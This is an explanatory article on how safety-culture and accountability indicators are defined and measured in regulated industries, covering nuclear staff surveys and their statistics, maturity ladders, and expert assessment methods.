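# Safety-culture and accountability indicators: how they are built, whether they predict lower risk, and whether they suit AI developers

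## What are safety culture and accountability culture, and why measure them?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. In an accountability culture, people and units take responsibility for their decisions, explain them to someone who can challenge them, and face consequences they see as fair. Regulators and firms in nuclear power, oil and gas, aviation, medicine and banking try to measure both, mostly with staff surveys, interviews, inspections and counts of reported errors. Similar measures now exist for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

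Regulators try to measure something as vague as culture because they need signs of how people behave when nobody is watching. An inspector sees only a small fraction of the decisions that a plant's staff make in a year. If a maintenance crew skips a check on a night shift, probably nobody outside the crew will hear of it. Explosions and core damage are also so rare that a badly run site can go for decades without one, and until then its record looks just like that of a well-run site.

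Regulators also need those signs early, but their role limits when they can intervene. *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (Alexander, 2004) described the nuclear regulator's job as making sure that operators comply with safety requirements, without intervening in management decisions until a serious incident has occurred or is imminent. That is late to intervene at a reactor, but culture is largely a matter of how managers run the plant, which regulators are supposed to leave alone. Culture indicators are therefore politically awkward as well as hard to build.

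### Where the term came from

The idea of safety culture is older than the term. *Safety Culture*, a 2002 survey by J. N. Sorensen for an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea to the "domino theory" of the 1930s, in which a social environment conducive to accidents is the first domino to fall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, NRC investigators concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were problems with management, not hardware.

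A group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In their first report on the accident, they called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating plant but did not define it. In their general safety principles of 1988, they mentioned personal dedication, accountability and a questioning attitude, but still did not define the term. Sorensen remarked that a reader at that stage could easily dismiss it as "another one of those things that seem like a good idea".

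The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) first defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. Taken literally, this describes only a good culture, so a plant either has safety culture or lacks it. For measurement, a neutral sense is more useful, in which every organisation with a shared history has some culture and safety carries more or less weight in it.

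The group then made the claim on which every indicator depends, that attitudes are intangible but "lead naturally to tangible manifestations" which an assessor can use to judge them. Alexander pointed out that the group offered no evidence for this. She also counted 143 questions in the group's list for judging a culture, and found no instruction on how to get from the answers to a verdict. The IAEA's later guidelines for review teams also lacked this instruction, and they told reviewers to avoid any suggestion of grading, rating or comparison. So the people who introduced the concept wanted an aid to self-examination. They had also foreseen that everybody in the industry would respond to a list of good practices by saying "But this is what we do already".

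In 1992 the IAEA group used new information to revise its 1986 account of the Chernobyl accident, which had given weight to the Soviet authorities' view that the operating staff were almost entirely to blame. The group now put far more emphasis on the reactor's design and acknowledged that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. Engineers had discovered the fault in the control rods at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The Chernobyl staff did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type. The group still thought the operators had acted badly at critical moments, but it found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors. A Soviet commission, whose report the group annexed to its own, added that psychologists had found Chernobyl's personnel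 no better and no worse than the staff of other Soviet plants.

Those psychologists studied personality rather than attitudes to safety, so their finding is only limited evidence about safety culture. Still, it seems quite possible that a staff survey at Chernobyl in 1985 would have looked ordinary for a Soviet plant, because many of the problems lay in design institutes and in a regulator that could not enforce its own rules.

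### What a questionnaire can reach

Many safety researchers borrow their model of culture from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it learns to cope with its problems. If the pattern works well enough, members come to consider it valid and teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

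*The Three Levels of Culture* (Schein, 2010) divides culture into three levels according to how visible they are to an observer. Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see, hear or read, from the dress code to the annual report. Espoused values are what members say they believe in. Basic assumptions are beliefs that members take for granted, usually without being aware of them. In Schein's view, these assumptions determine what people notice and do.

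Suppose that at a refinery, the artefact is a card that authorises any worker to stop a job. The espoused value is that safety comes before production, and nearly everyone on the site would say so in good faith. The unspoken assumption is that people who stop jobs do not get promoted. A survey item such as "I can stop work if I think it is unsafe" covers the card and the value. It may also reveal the assumption if respondents have thought about it and answer candidly, but neither is guaranteed.

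Schein himself objected to questionnaires for a slightly different reason. Whoever writes the items has to decide in advance which dimensions matter, but can't know whether those dimensions are salient in a given organisation until someone has examined the deeper levels of its culture. He also doubted that surveys could measure something as abstract as culture at all. He recommended a slower method, in which an outsider observes the organisation, interviews people, notes where their behaviour contradicts what they profess, and then works with motivated insiders to find out what drives the contradiction. This is close to what a good inspector already does, but it is expensive and doesn't produce a number that a regulator can compare across sites.

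Counting things instead of asking people does not solve this problem. Alexander classed performance indicators as artefacts, which are easy to observe but don't show why things are as they are. For example, a backlog of overdue repairs might reflect indifference to safety or a shortage of spare parts.

Schein thought that an organisation with frequent turnover or no common history may have no overarching culture, and that units of the same organisation can have conflicting cultures. An average score for the whole firm could then describe nobody in it, so survey designers test for agreement within groups before they report a group score.

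For these reasons, researchers usually use a more modest term, safety climate, for what surveys measure. It means how much priority employees think safety really has at a given time. A common comparison likens culture to an organisation's personality and climate to its mood. Schein called climate "only a surface manifestation of culture", and meant it as a criticism of research that stops there. Even if his description is right, perceptions of what managers really want may guide behaviour quite well, whatever assumptions lie below them, and a regulator who can measure only climate may still learn something useful. Whether that is so is an empirical question. But reporting the results of a climate survey as "culture" is misleading, because it lets readers suppose that the survey examined the organisation's deeper and more stable assumptions.

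### Answering for decisions, and owning up to mistakes

"Accountability" is similarly ambiguous. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes the mechanism in more detail. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which might be a board, a court or a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

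This gives an assessor something definite to check. A firm may name a responsible executive for every risk, but if nobody can question that executive, or if the executive would face no consequences whatever the answer, the firm lacks the mechanism of accountability, even if its people sincerely hold accountability as a virtue. Accountability culture, as regulated industries use the term, needs some of both. The arrangement has to exist, and people have to treat it as normal and fair.

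The accountability mechanism works mainly after the event, as *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes, and it includes sanctions. Safety depends on information that arrives before the event, often from the people who would be sanctioned. Suppose a technician wires a pump the wrong way round, notices an hour later and corrects it before it causes harm. If her employer punishes errors, she has good reason to say nothing. Then nobody redesigns the connector, and the next technician makes the same mistake, and this time it causes harm. An organisation that holds people to account too eagerly may therefore learn less about its own hazards.

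The usual compromise is called just culture, under which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but still face sanctions for reckless acts. The psychologist James Reason first set out the full theory in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, where he argued that just culture creates the trust people need before they will report. Discipline depends on the behaviour rather than the damage, so an honest slip that wrecks a turbine leads to retraining, while a deliberate breach that harms nobody can lead to dismissal. The IAEA group had described the same balance in 1991, when it wanted managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience and to discipline staff for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages people to conceal errors.

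Just culture mostly shifts the tension to whoever must decide which acts were honest and which were reckless. That decision usually comes after the outcome is known, often under pressure to find a culprit, and staff will report only if they trust the person deciding. This dependence on trust also complicates measurement. A site that records twice as many errors as its neighbour may be twice as careless, or its staff may be less afraid to report them. The IAEA group took the second possibility seriously and counted the reporting of errors with no apparent consequences as a sign of good attitudes.

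### Warnings and results

A lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already happened, such as injuries or radioactive releases. A leading indicator, such as survey answers about pressure to cut corners, is measured before harm occurs and is supposed to warn of it. Lagging indicators directly measure what people want to avoid, while leading indicators are available early enough to help prevent it, if they do predict it.

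Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the harm in question. The IAEA group's measures of plant performance included unplanned shutdowns, the number and severity of significant events, pending work orders and how long safety systems were unavailable. An unplanned shutdown is a lagging indicator of equipment trouble. For core damage it is a leading indicator at best, and perhaps a poor one, since a shutdown may also show that the protection system works and that operators are willing to lose a day's output. The group put more trust in how a plant responds to such events, and regarded the thoroughness of its reviews and the strength of its corrections as important indicators of culture.

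The kind of harm matters at least as much. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions or core damage. Personal safety concerns everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Firms track personal injuries because they are common enough to count every month, but a falling injury rate does not prove that the plant is under control. Anderson, writing in 2004 about sites with major hazards, argued that the rate at which dangerous substances escape from pipes and vessels is a better guide, and that British studies found no significant correlation between this rate and the rate of injuries that cost working time. He also drew on a study of more than 700 such escapes in the 1990s. Of the 110 that arose from maintenance, 17 came from a failure to make sure that staff followed the planned procedures. In the other 93, the organisation had not provided adequate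 procedures. Urging workers to be more careful would have done little to prevent those 93, although it might well have reduced personal injuries.

### Who holds the measuring stick

Self-regulation means that firms or their industry body write, check or enforce the rules, with or without a state regulator behind them. In its purest form, a firm sets its own standards, judges itself and answers to nobody outside. The IAEA group used the term in a milder sense, to mean regular internal review by competent people from outside the normal chain of command, conducted so that it does not look like an attempt to find someone to blame. Regulation by an industry body falls between the pure and state-backed forms. For example, after Three Mile Island, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise the standard of plant operation across the industry.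 In the state-backed form, the operator keeps the primary responsibility for safety, as the IAEA group insisted it should, and a public authority sets requirements and can enforce them.

The case for state enforcement of the arrangement is that production pressure never goes away. In its second report on Chernobyl, the IAEA group concluded that safety under such pressure requires a dedicated operator and a strong, independent regulator with proper resources and enforcement powers, and that the Soviet Union had no such regime. Soviet regulations had included many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them.

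Attaching consequences to the indicators can make them less reliable, though. A manager who surveys staff privately wants to hear bad news. Once a score can affect a licence, a bonus or a firm's reputation, everyone involved has a reason to make it look better, and the easiest way is to change the survey answers.

### What every indicator assumes

All these measures rest on roughly the same causal story. Senior managers set priorities, more through what they fund and reward than through what they announce. Staff perceive those priorities and adjust how they work, including whether they follow a slow procedure or mention an odd noise. Over time, this behaviour maintains or weakens the defences that keep a fault from becoming a disaster, such as alarms, inspections and backup systems. When enough of these defences are weak at once, an ordinary fault becomes an accident. The NRC survey suggested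 that culture may matter particularly in complex, well-defended systems because it reduces latent errors, which are mistakes that have no effect until something else goes wrong. It also found that belief in a link between culture and safe operation was widespread, but that researchers were still looking for reliable indicators.

This causal chain is plausible, but an indicator that measures one step in it is evidence about the final outcome only if every step in between holds. Staff may see that managers care about safety and still lack the time or knowledge to act on it. Causation can also run backwards, since an accident at a plant will probably make later survey answers there more negative. Or a third factor, such as money, may both keep staff content and pay for new equipment.

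It helps to separate three claims that people tend to make together about safety surveys. If a refinery scores 4.2 out of 5, the descriptive claim is that the score accurately reflects how people there think and work. The predictive claim is that refineries with higher scores now will have fewer accidents later. The causal claim is that if managers raise the score to 4.6, the risk will fall. Each claim can be true without the next being true. A score can describe a workforce accurately without predicting explosions, and a score that does predict accidents may do so only because refineries with newer equipment tend to score higher.

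Which claims must hold depends on how a culture score is used. A regulator deciding which of forty sites to inspect first needs the score only to predict risk. A regulator that orders a company to improve its culture, and accepts a better score as proof that it has, also relies on the claim that improving the culture lowers risk.

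## How is a safety-culture survey built and scored?

Most safety-culture surveys follow a design that the psychologist Dov Zohar published in 1980, six years before the IAEA's experts introduced the term "safety culture". Zohar gave workers in 20 Israeli industrial firms a 40-item questionnaire about how much safety mattered where they worked. *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate* credits him with the first formal definition of safety climate. Zohar found that workers in the same firm tended to agree with one another, and that safety inspectors judged the safety programmes to be better in firms with higher scores. Workers' view of management was one of the two dimensions that mattered most, and later surveys have covered management's commitment to safety more often than any other theme.

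In the summer of 2010 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), working with the NRC, surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. The survey shows how designers build such a questionnaire today. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes the method and results. Koves, of INPO, and Barnes, of the NRC, also defended the survey before an NRC advisory committee later in 2010, and in the transcript they are unusually frank about the choices they made.

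### Deciding what to ask

A designer first has to decide what the survey should measure. In *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011) present a 50-item survey for workplaces of all kinds. They define safety climate as a group's shared perceptions of how managers and colleagues handle safety. They leave out respondents' own attitudes and their sense of how risky the job is, because those depend heavily on personality. Respondents report on the group, so the items begin "We who work here" rather than "I". The researchers considered separate questions about top managers, site managers and first-line supervisors, but decided against them because workers may not be able to tell the levels apart and the questionnaire would have become two or three times as long.

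INPO's survey was much broader. Koves started from a 73-item questionnaire that a group of utilities already used, edited most of the items, and checked that at least five or six of them covered each trait on a list from an expert workshop. NRC staff then added material from the IAEA, from their own inspection programme and from published surveys of hospitals, building sites and offshore platforms. The resulting survey had 110 items. Koves told the committee that this was very long, but that he would rather not be accused of leaving something out. Respondents rated each statement, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or answered that they did not know.

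Using a broad set of questions reduces the problem that Schein saw in questionnaires but doesn't remove it, because respondents can only answer questions that some expert thought to include.

### Trying the items out

Writers of survey items are poor judges of how other people will read them. To test this, Kines and his team wrote a definition of each dimension on a sheet of paper and each of 41 draft items about the workgroup on a card, then asked six people who knew nothing about safety research to place each card on the sheet that suited it best. On average, only 52% of the placements matched the intended dimension. For 16 items, fewer than half did, and the team reworded, moved or dropped some of these. Six people is a tiny sample, but the test took little effort and exposed problems that a panel of specialists might well have missed.

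Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned its own questionnaire from the University of Manchester. The researchers asked nuclear workers to read draft items and think aloud, so that an interviewer could tell whether each item was clear and relevant (Shaw, 2023, *Development of a safety culture model and measure*).

Designers disagree about whether to include negative statements, such as "managers here ignore safety rules". If every item is positive, a respondent who agrees with everything out of habit or boredom produces an excellent score. The INPO survey had only positive items. When the committee's chairman, Dennis Bley, asked about this, Koves replied that most people answer thoughtfully. He added that when a negative item gives odd results, the analyst can't tell whether the item is bad or the wording confused people.

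The Nordic data partly support both men. In the first study, positive and negative items tended to group separately regardless of their subject, which is the kind of confusion Koves wanted to avoid. But 93 of 753 construction workers, about one in eight, answered at least one page as though they had not noticed the reversed items, and the team excluded them. Koves is right that most people read the questions, but without reversed items an analyst has little chance of finding those who don't.

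### Sorting the items into factors

After collecting the answers, designers use factor analysis to find groups of items, called factors, whose ratings rise and fall together. People who rate one item in a factor higher than most respondents do also tend to rate the others higher than most. Items with the same average don't necessarily belong to the same factor, because two items can both average 5.6 even if the people who rate one high rate the other low. An item's "loading" measures how closely its ratings follow the group's.

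Morrow and colleagues split their respondents into two random halves. In the first half, they found nine interpretable factors that together accounted for 58% of the variation in the answers. They then cut 50 items from the questionnaire and kept 60, looking to remove items that loaded on no factor, drew many blanks or "don't know" answers, correlated weakly with the rest, or nearly duplicated another item. They tested whether the same nine-factor structure fitted the other half of the sample. They judged the fit adequate, although one of their two fit indices was .88, slightly below the .90 that researchers usually look for.

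The largest factor was management commitment to safety, with 20 items. The others were willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, the priority of safety, and training quality. The software produces lists of items, and a person names each list by deciding what its items have in common. Bley called this "a judgment thing", and Koves agreed. For instance, some items about knowledge of the plant ended up under "questioning attitude". Koves explained that nobody can ask good questions about a plant they don't understand. That is plausible, but he thought of it after seeing the result, and a manager who sees only the label on a chart wouldn't guess that the score is partly about plant knowledge.

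The nine factors are also unlikely to be nine separate things. Barnes compared them to the verbal and numerical parts of an intelligence test, whose scores differ but share a large general factor. Across sites, the score for management commitment correlated .98 with the whole-survey score, and decision-making correlated .89 with communication. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry about Safety Culture*, found a similar pattern in a different survey of 21,059 respondents at US nuclear organisations. One factor, made up of management's systems, decisions and behaviour, accounted for 75% of the items' shared variance. In the Nordic study, three factors about management correlated with one another at .83 or more.

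These surveys seem to measure mainly one thing, roughly what staff think of how management treats safety. That is useful to know, but the data can rarely show that a site's communication is weak while its decision-making is strong, as a manager might conclude from a bar chart with nine bars.

The factors also vary between workforces. In 1991, *A safety climate measure for construction sites* reported testing an earlier three-factor model on 384 building workers in Baltimore. The statistical method better suited to the data supported two factors instead. When AREVA, a nuclear fuel company, gave its fuel staff almost the same questionnaire that INPO had used, Koves recognised many of the same themes but found the factors "a little muddier" and had to take more liberty in naming them.

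### Reliability, or whether the items hang together

The figure that survey vendors quote most often is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale. In its simplest form,

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. It approaches 1 as the items become more alike or more numerous. Researchers commonly accept .70 or more. The INPO survey reached .98 overall.

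Much of the .98 alpha comes from the length of the questionnaire. Using the alpha formula, we estimate that the 60 items have an average correlation of only about .45. Ten items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about .89. Length also makes comparisons between factors misleading. Management commitment has an alpha of .96 with 20 items and personal responsibility has .77 with three, but we estimate that their average correlations are similar, at about .55 and .53. The pruning also contributes to the high alpha, since removing items that correlate weakly with the rest tends to raise the average correlation.

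Alpha also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. If workers rate every item according to their opinion of the plant manager, alpha will be high even if the safety valves are faulty.

### From people to plants

Regulators want a score for each plant, but the survey produces scores for individuals. The average of these scores describes the plant only if people at the same plant give similar answers and answers differ between plants. Statisticians check this with an F ratio, which compares the variation between plants with the variation among people in the same plant. An F of about 1 means that knowing where people work doesn't help predict their answers. For the INPO survey as a whole, F was 3.71.

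Two statistics follow from it. ICC(1) is the share of all the variation in individual answers that lies between sites. ICC(2) is the reliability of a site's average, or roughly how far the averages would keep their order if INPO drew another sample of people from the same sites. With k respondents per site,

ICC(1) = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

ICC(2) = (F − 1) / F

With F = 3.71 and about 46 respondents a site, ICC(1) is 2.71 / 48.71, or about .06, and ICC(2) is 2.71 / 3.71, or about .73 (approximate arithmetic). So only about 6% of the variation is between plants, and the other 94% is disagreement among people at the same plant, plus noise. The plant averages are still fairly stable because averaging 46 people cancels much of the noise. With ten respondents a site, ICC(2) would fall to about .37.

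Morrow and colleagues report that ICC(1) was statistically significant for the whole survey and for all nine factors, and that ICC(2) passed the usual cutoff of .70 for the whole survey and four factors. The shortcut formula puts only management commitment clearly above .70, with decision-making just below it. Morrow and colleagues seem to have used a different calculation, since they say that the passing ICC(2) values exceeded .70 "at all sites". Their calculation is the one to follow because they had the raw data. On either calculation, at least five of the nine factor averages are too unstable to meet the usual standard.

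Willingness to raise concerns is probably among them. Its F ratio was 2.06, which gives an ICC(2) of about .51 by the shortcut. To reach .70, INPO would have needed about 100 answers from each site instead of 46. This is a problem because willingness to raise concerns is one of the things regulators would most like to compare between plants.

The overall mean was 5.61, with a standard deviation of .79, which, judging by its size, must describe individuals rather than plants. Combined with the ICC, this implies that a plant's true average typically differs from the industry's by about .19 of a point. The 95% margin of error on a plant's average is slightly larger, at about .22 either way, so the survey can separate plants near the top from plants near the bottom but can't reliably rank those in the middle.

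### How agreement can mislead

Researchers often justify aggregation with a different statistic, r_wg, which measures agreement within a single group:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers and σ² is the variance that random answers would produce. With seven options, σ² is (7² − 1) / 12 = 4. An r_wg of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and researchers commonly treat .70 as enough agreement.

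Morrow and colleagues did not report r_wg, but a made-up plant shows the problem with it. Suppose half the staff tick 5 and the other half tick 6. The variance is .25, so r_wg is 1 − .25/4, or about .94, which suggests strong agreement. If staff at every other plant answer the same way, every plant has an r_wg of .94, but the survey can't distinguish between them. The statistic is high because it compares these answers with random ticking across the whole scale, which is far too easy a standard to beat when hardly anyone uses the bottom half. If we assume instead that uninformative answers would be spread evenly over 5, 6 and 7, σ² drops from 4 to about .67 and the same plant's r_wg falls to about .63.

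Something close to this happened in the INPO survey with the personal responsibility for safety factor. Its three items come nearest to measuring whether individuals feel accountable, and one of them reads "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, with a standard deviation of .52. Treating the factor as a single item gives an r_wg of roughly .93, which means people agreed almost perfectly. The F ratio of 1.42 was the lowest of the nine and implies that about 1% of the variation lay between plants, so their agreement had almost nothing to do with where they worked.

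This is a ceiling effect. When nearly everyone scores at the top of the scale, the scale cannot show who is better. Morrow and her co-authors suggest that people answer more favourably about their own attitudes than about their colleagues or their employer, and they doubt that the factor is as useful or valid as the others. Their doubt seems reasonable, since few nuclear workers will say on a survey that raising safety concerns is somebody else's job.

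Questionnaires may still be able to measure accountability. In the British survey that Shaw describes, accountability was the lowest-scoring dimension, at 3.44 out of 5, which left room for higher scores. The difference probably lies in the questions. The Manchester team's two accountability scales covered whether people at all levels are held to account for how they act on safety, and whether the organisation blames people for errors or treats them justly. Respondents can be much more candid about whether their bosses are held to account than about whether they themselves would speak up. These questions also come closer to Bovens's mechanism, in which somebody can ask for an explanation and impose consequences.

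### Who answers, and how honestly

An outside contractor invited 6,333 randomly chosen people, about 100 at each site. Of these, 3,031 (48%) responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. Bley worried that the people who replied might differ from those who didn't. Koves conceded that this is always a concern, but pointed to the central limit theorem and the goal of at least 30 respondents a site. Thirty replies limit the random error, but they don't show what the people who didn't reply think. Suppose that 48 people at a plant reply with an average of 5.6, and the 52 who don't reply would have averaged 5.2. The true average is then about 5.4, so the survey is off by about 0.2, which is as large as the typical difference between plants.

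Koves argued more convincingly that the site scores correlated with measures of plant performance about as strongly as in earlier research with higher response rates. That would have been less likely if the replies had been badly unrepresentative. Barnes seems right that the response rate was adequate for research across the industry, but that anyone judging the culture of a single organisation would want to be sure of the rate inside it.

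The mix of respondents matters as well as their number. Miller and colleagues found that managers almost always had a more positive view of safety culture than the people they managed. If a larger share of respondents are managers this year than last, the score goes up even if nothing at the site has changed.

Staff may also fear that someone will identify them. Respondents to Miller's surveys gave no names, yet about a fifth declined to state their age and about a fifth their sex. Such caution may be reasonable. INPO's questionnaire asked for each person's plant, work group and status as employee or contractor. About 3% of respondents worked in chemistry, or one or two people at a typical site, so anyone who saw the individual answers could probably have identified them. A contractor handled the answers, which helps reassure staff if they believe it. INPO and the NRC were also wary of each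 other, and masked the data so that neither could see which sites the other's figures came from.

Respondents may also flatter themselves or their plant. Nuclear workers know what a good answer looks like, because INPO has distributed its principles of safety culture throughout the industry. When Bley raised this with Koves, Koves thought it unlikely that people had memorised some sixty detailed attributes, but workers can guess without memorising them that a nuclear operator is supposed to put safety before production. Said Abdel-Khalik, another member of the committee, suggested that the scores might be "more aspirational" than real. Koves again replied that they correlate with what happens at the plants. That correlation shows that the answers contain some information, but it doesn't show how much flattery they also contain.

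Translation adds a further difficulty when a survey compares countries. The Nordic team wrote its questionnaire in English, had it translated into five languages, and had other people translate it back to catch changes of meaning. But back-translation can't detect differences in how people tend to answer. Finns may still agree more mildly than Danes with an accurately translated item, even if their safety climate is equally good. The team tested for this statistically, found that nine items about management worked differently between countries, and dropped them. It could do so because it had spare items. A multinational that hurriedly translates its American survey probably has no spare items and doesn't run the test.

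### The main questionnaires compared

Hospitals mostly use two other instruments. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which researchers developed from a survey of airline crews, covers teamwork and job satisfaction as well as safety. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a survey that focuses more narrowly on patient safety, including how a unit responds to error and how freely staff speak up. Both resemble INPO's questionnaire in form.

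| Questionnaire | Made for | Items | Dimensions | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO survey, 2010 | US nuclear plants | 60 | 9 | 7 points |
| NOSACQ-50 | Workplaces in general | 50 | 7 | 4 points |
| Safety Attitudes Questionnaire | Hospital units | About 60, with shorter versions | 6 | 5 points |
| AHRQ hospital survey, version 2.0 | Hospitals | 32 | 10 | 5 points |
| British nuclear regulator's survey, 2023 | British nuclear sites | 60, 30 or 15 | 6, with 15 subdivisions | 5 points |

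Kines and colleagues validated NOSACQ-50 largely against the same respondents' reports of their own motivation and behaviour, and a cheerful person will rate both the climate and their own conduct highly. Their first sample was 97% male and came entirely from the construction industry.

The stress recognition dimension of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire covers whether respondents admit that tiredness or a heavy workload impairs their own performance. Averaging these answers across a ward makes little sense, because they reflect respondents' attitudes rather than their perceptions of the ward. INPO's personal responsibility items have much the same fault.

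AHRQ scores are percentages of favourable answers, so they are easy to explain to a hospital board. But a ward where everyone agrees gets the same score as one where everyone strongly agrees. Hospitals can compare their scores with a national database, but it includes only hospitals that chose to join.

All of these surveys involve a trade-off between length and detail. The Manchester team produced versions with four, two or one item for each of its survey's 15 subdivisions, and Shaw reports that the shorter versions are no less valid. However, they give less detail to anyone deciding what to fix.

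### What counts as a good score

Morrow and colleagues state that there are no established thresholds for a healthy or unhealthy safety culture, and they don't propose one. Their average score of 5.61 means that respondents generally agreed with a series of favourable statements, and how readily people agree depends on the wording. They also say that organisations with quite different cultures might be equally safe, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a single threshold.

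In practice, organisations compare themselves with one another. Each participant in the British survey received its own averages beside the industry's, and was told whether it ranked in the top quarter, the middle or the bottom quarter of the 15 organisations that took part. Because everyone answered the same items, this comparison corrects for wording that is easy to agree with. But some organisations will always be in the top quarter and others in the bottom, whether all 15 are excellent or all 15 are bad. The ranks also stay the same if standards fall equally across the industry.

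Shaw also interprets the absolute scores, inferring from an average of 4.4 out of 5 on the "challenge" dimension that levels of challenge in the British nuclear industry are very high. The survey shows only that workers readily agreed with the statements about challenge. Without answers from an industry where people are known not to challenge one another, we can't tell whether 4.4 is high. The regulator and the Manchester team recommend using the scores as a diagnostic, alongside interviews and other evidence.

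## What indicators are used besides surveys?

Instead of relying on a questionnaire, assessors can match a site to written descriptions of better and worse cultures, send experts to study it, count events in its safety records, or analyse data that the firm produced for another purpose. Each method still depends on somebody's judgement about what the evidence means, and that judgement is easy to overlook when the result is a number or a level.

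### Maturity ladders

A maturity ladder describes organisations at successive stages, from those that neglect safety to those that excel at it. Many ladders derive from Ron Westrum's 1993 classification of organisations by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information and blame one another. In a bureaucratic one, information follows the rules and tends to stay within departments. In a generative one, people share information openly and learn from failures.

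In 2001 the psychologist Patrick Hudson expanded Westrum's three types into five levels. *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, describes them alongside other maturity models. A pathological firm invests very little in safety. A reactive firm makes improvements only after an incident. A calculative firm (Westrum's bureaucratic type) has formal systems, runs audits and encourages reporting. A proactive firm looks for problems before they cause harm, and in a generative firm safety is part of how everybody works.

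The detailed descriptions came largely from interviews. Dianne Parker, Hudson and a colleague asked experienced oil-company managers what a company at each level would look like on topics such as audits, accident investigation and contractor management. They arranged the answers in a grid, with a short description for each topic at each level. The descriptions are realistic and use language the industry recognises. But the interviewers supplied the levels and their order, so the answers can't be evidence that the order is right.

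Most later ladders adapt earlier ones. In *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications from 2000 to early 2017 and found that 28 used levels based on Westrum's types. Some ladder developers renamed the levels to suit their industry. For example, one ladder for construction firms runs from "starting blocks" to "sprinting".

An assessor usually places a site at a level by asking staff which description fits best, in a questionnaire, interviews or a workshop, and then combining the answers. Curti and colleagues report several ways of combining them. Researchers studying construction in China averaged the answers and gave each level a range of scores, while researchers studying drilling in Iran looked at how often participants chose each level.

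These methods can give different results. If 15% of a site's staff choose level 1, 20% level 2, 25% level 3 and 40% level 4, the average is 2.9, which rounds to level 3 (calculative), but the most common answer is level 4 (proactive). Averaging also assumes that the steps are equally large, so that moving from pathological to reactive counts as much as moving from proactive to generative. Reporting a single level also omits that 35% of the staff chose one of the bottom two levels.

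A firm's rating also depends on which ladder is used. A firm that defines safety mainly as following rules is at the second of four stages on the curve that the chemical company DuPont developed in 1995. It is also at the second of five on the ladder that Mark Fleming developed for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). On Hudson's ladder, it would probably be at the third.

The order of the levels seems almost untested. Goncalves Filho and Waterson found no check of reliability or validity in 18 of the 41 publications they reviewed. Curti and colleagues reviewed 17 newer studies, 12 of which developed or adapted a ladder, and only two of those 12 ladders had been tested for validity. Mulyasari, Ciptomulyono and Sudiarno (2023), in *A Critical Review of Safety Culture Maturity Model Tools*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 52 articles.

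The usual checks, such as calculating Cronbach's alpha or asking employees whether the descriptions seem accurate, don't test whether firms move through the levels in order. A proper test would follow many firms for years and record whether they pass through the levels in sequence, skip some, or slip back. A simpler test would be to check whether firms with the features of level 4 nearly always have those of level 3 as well. The safety researcher Andrew Hale called for long-term studies in 2006, when he wrote that we know "little or nothing" about whether a company can move up the scale.

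Goncalves Filho and Waterson doubt that firms progress as steadily as the ladders imply, since beliefs about safety can strengthen and weaken again within a short time. They think the ladders are useful mainly for the discussion they prompt. That seems right, because a crew arguing over whether its site is reactive or calculative may bring up useful things that no questionnaire covers, even if the levels are in the wrong order. But the value of that discussion doesn't give a regulator grounds to treat level 4 as safer than level 3.

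### Expert assessment

Experts can look for the contradictions between words and behaviour that Schein thought surveys would miss. A team following the IAEA's method reads documents, hands out a questionnaire, observes meetings and work, interviews individuals and runs focus groups. The team first describes what it has found and tries to work out which shared assumptions would explain it. It then compares the result with the IAEA's list of what a strong safety culture looks like. The list comes second because an assessor who started with it would tend to find only what is on it. The assessment usually produces a set of themes with examples rather than a score.

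Comparing evidence from different methods on the same question is called triangulation. At the refinery where any worker may stop an unsafe job, the documents show that everyone carries the card, and people in focus groups say they would use it. But the work log shows that nobody has stopped a job in two years, and an observer hears a supervisor ask a fitter whether his worry can wait until Monday. Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that workers don't really believe they can stop a job. The assessors can ask about this in the next interviews.

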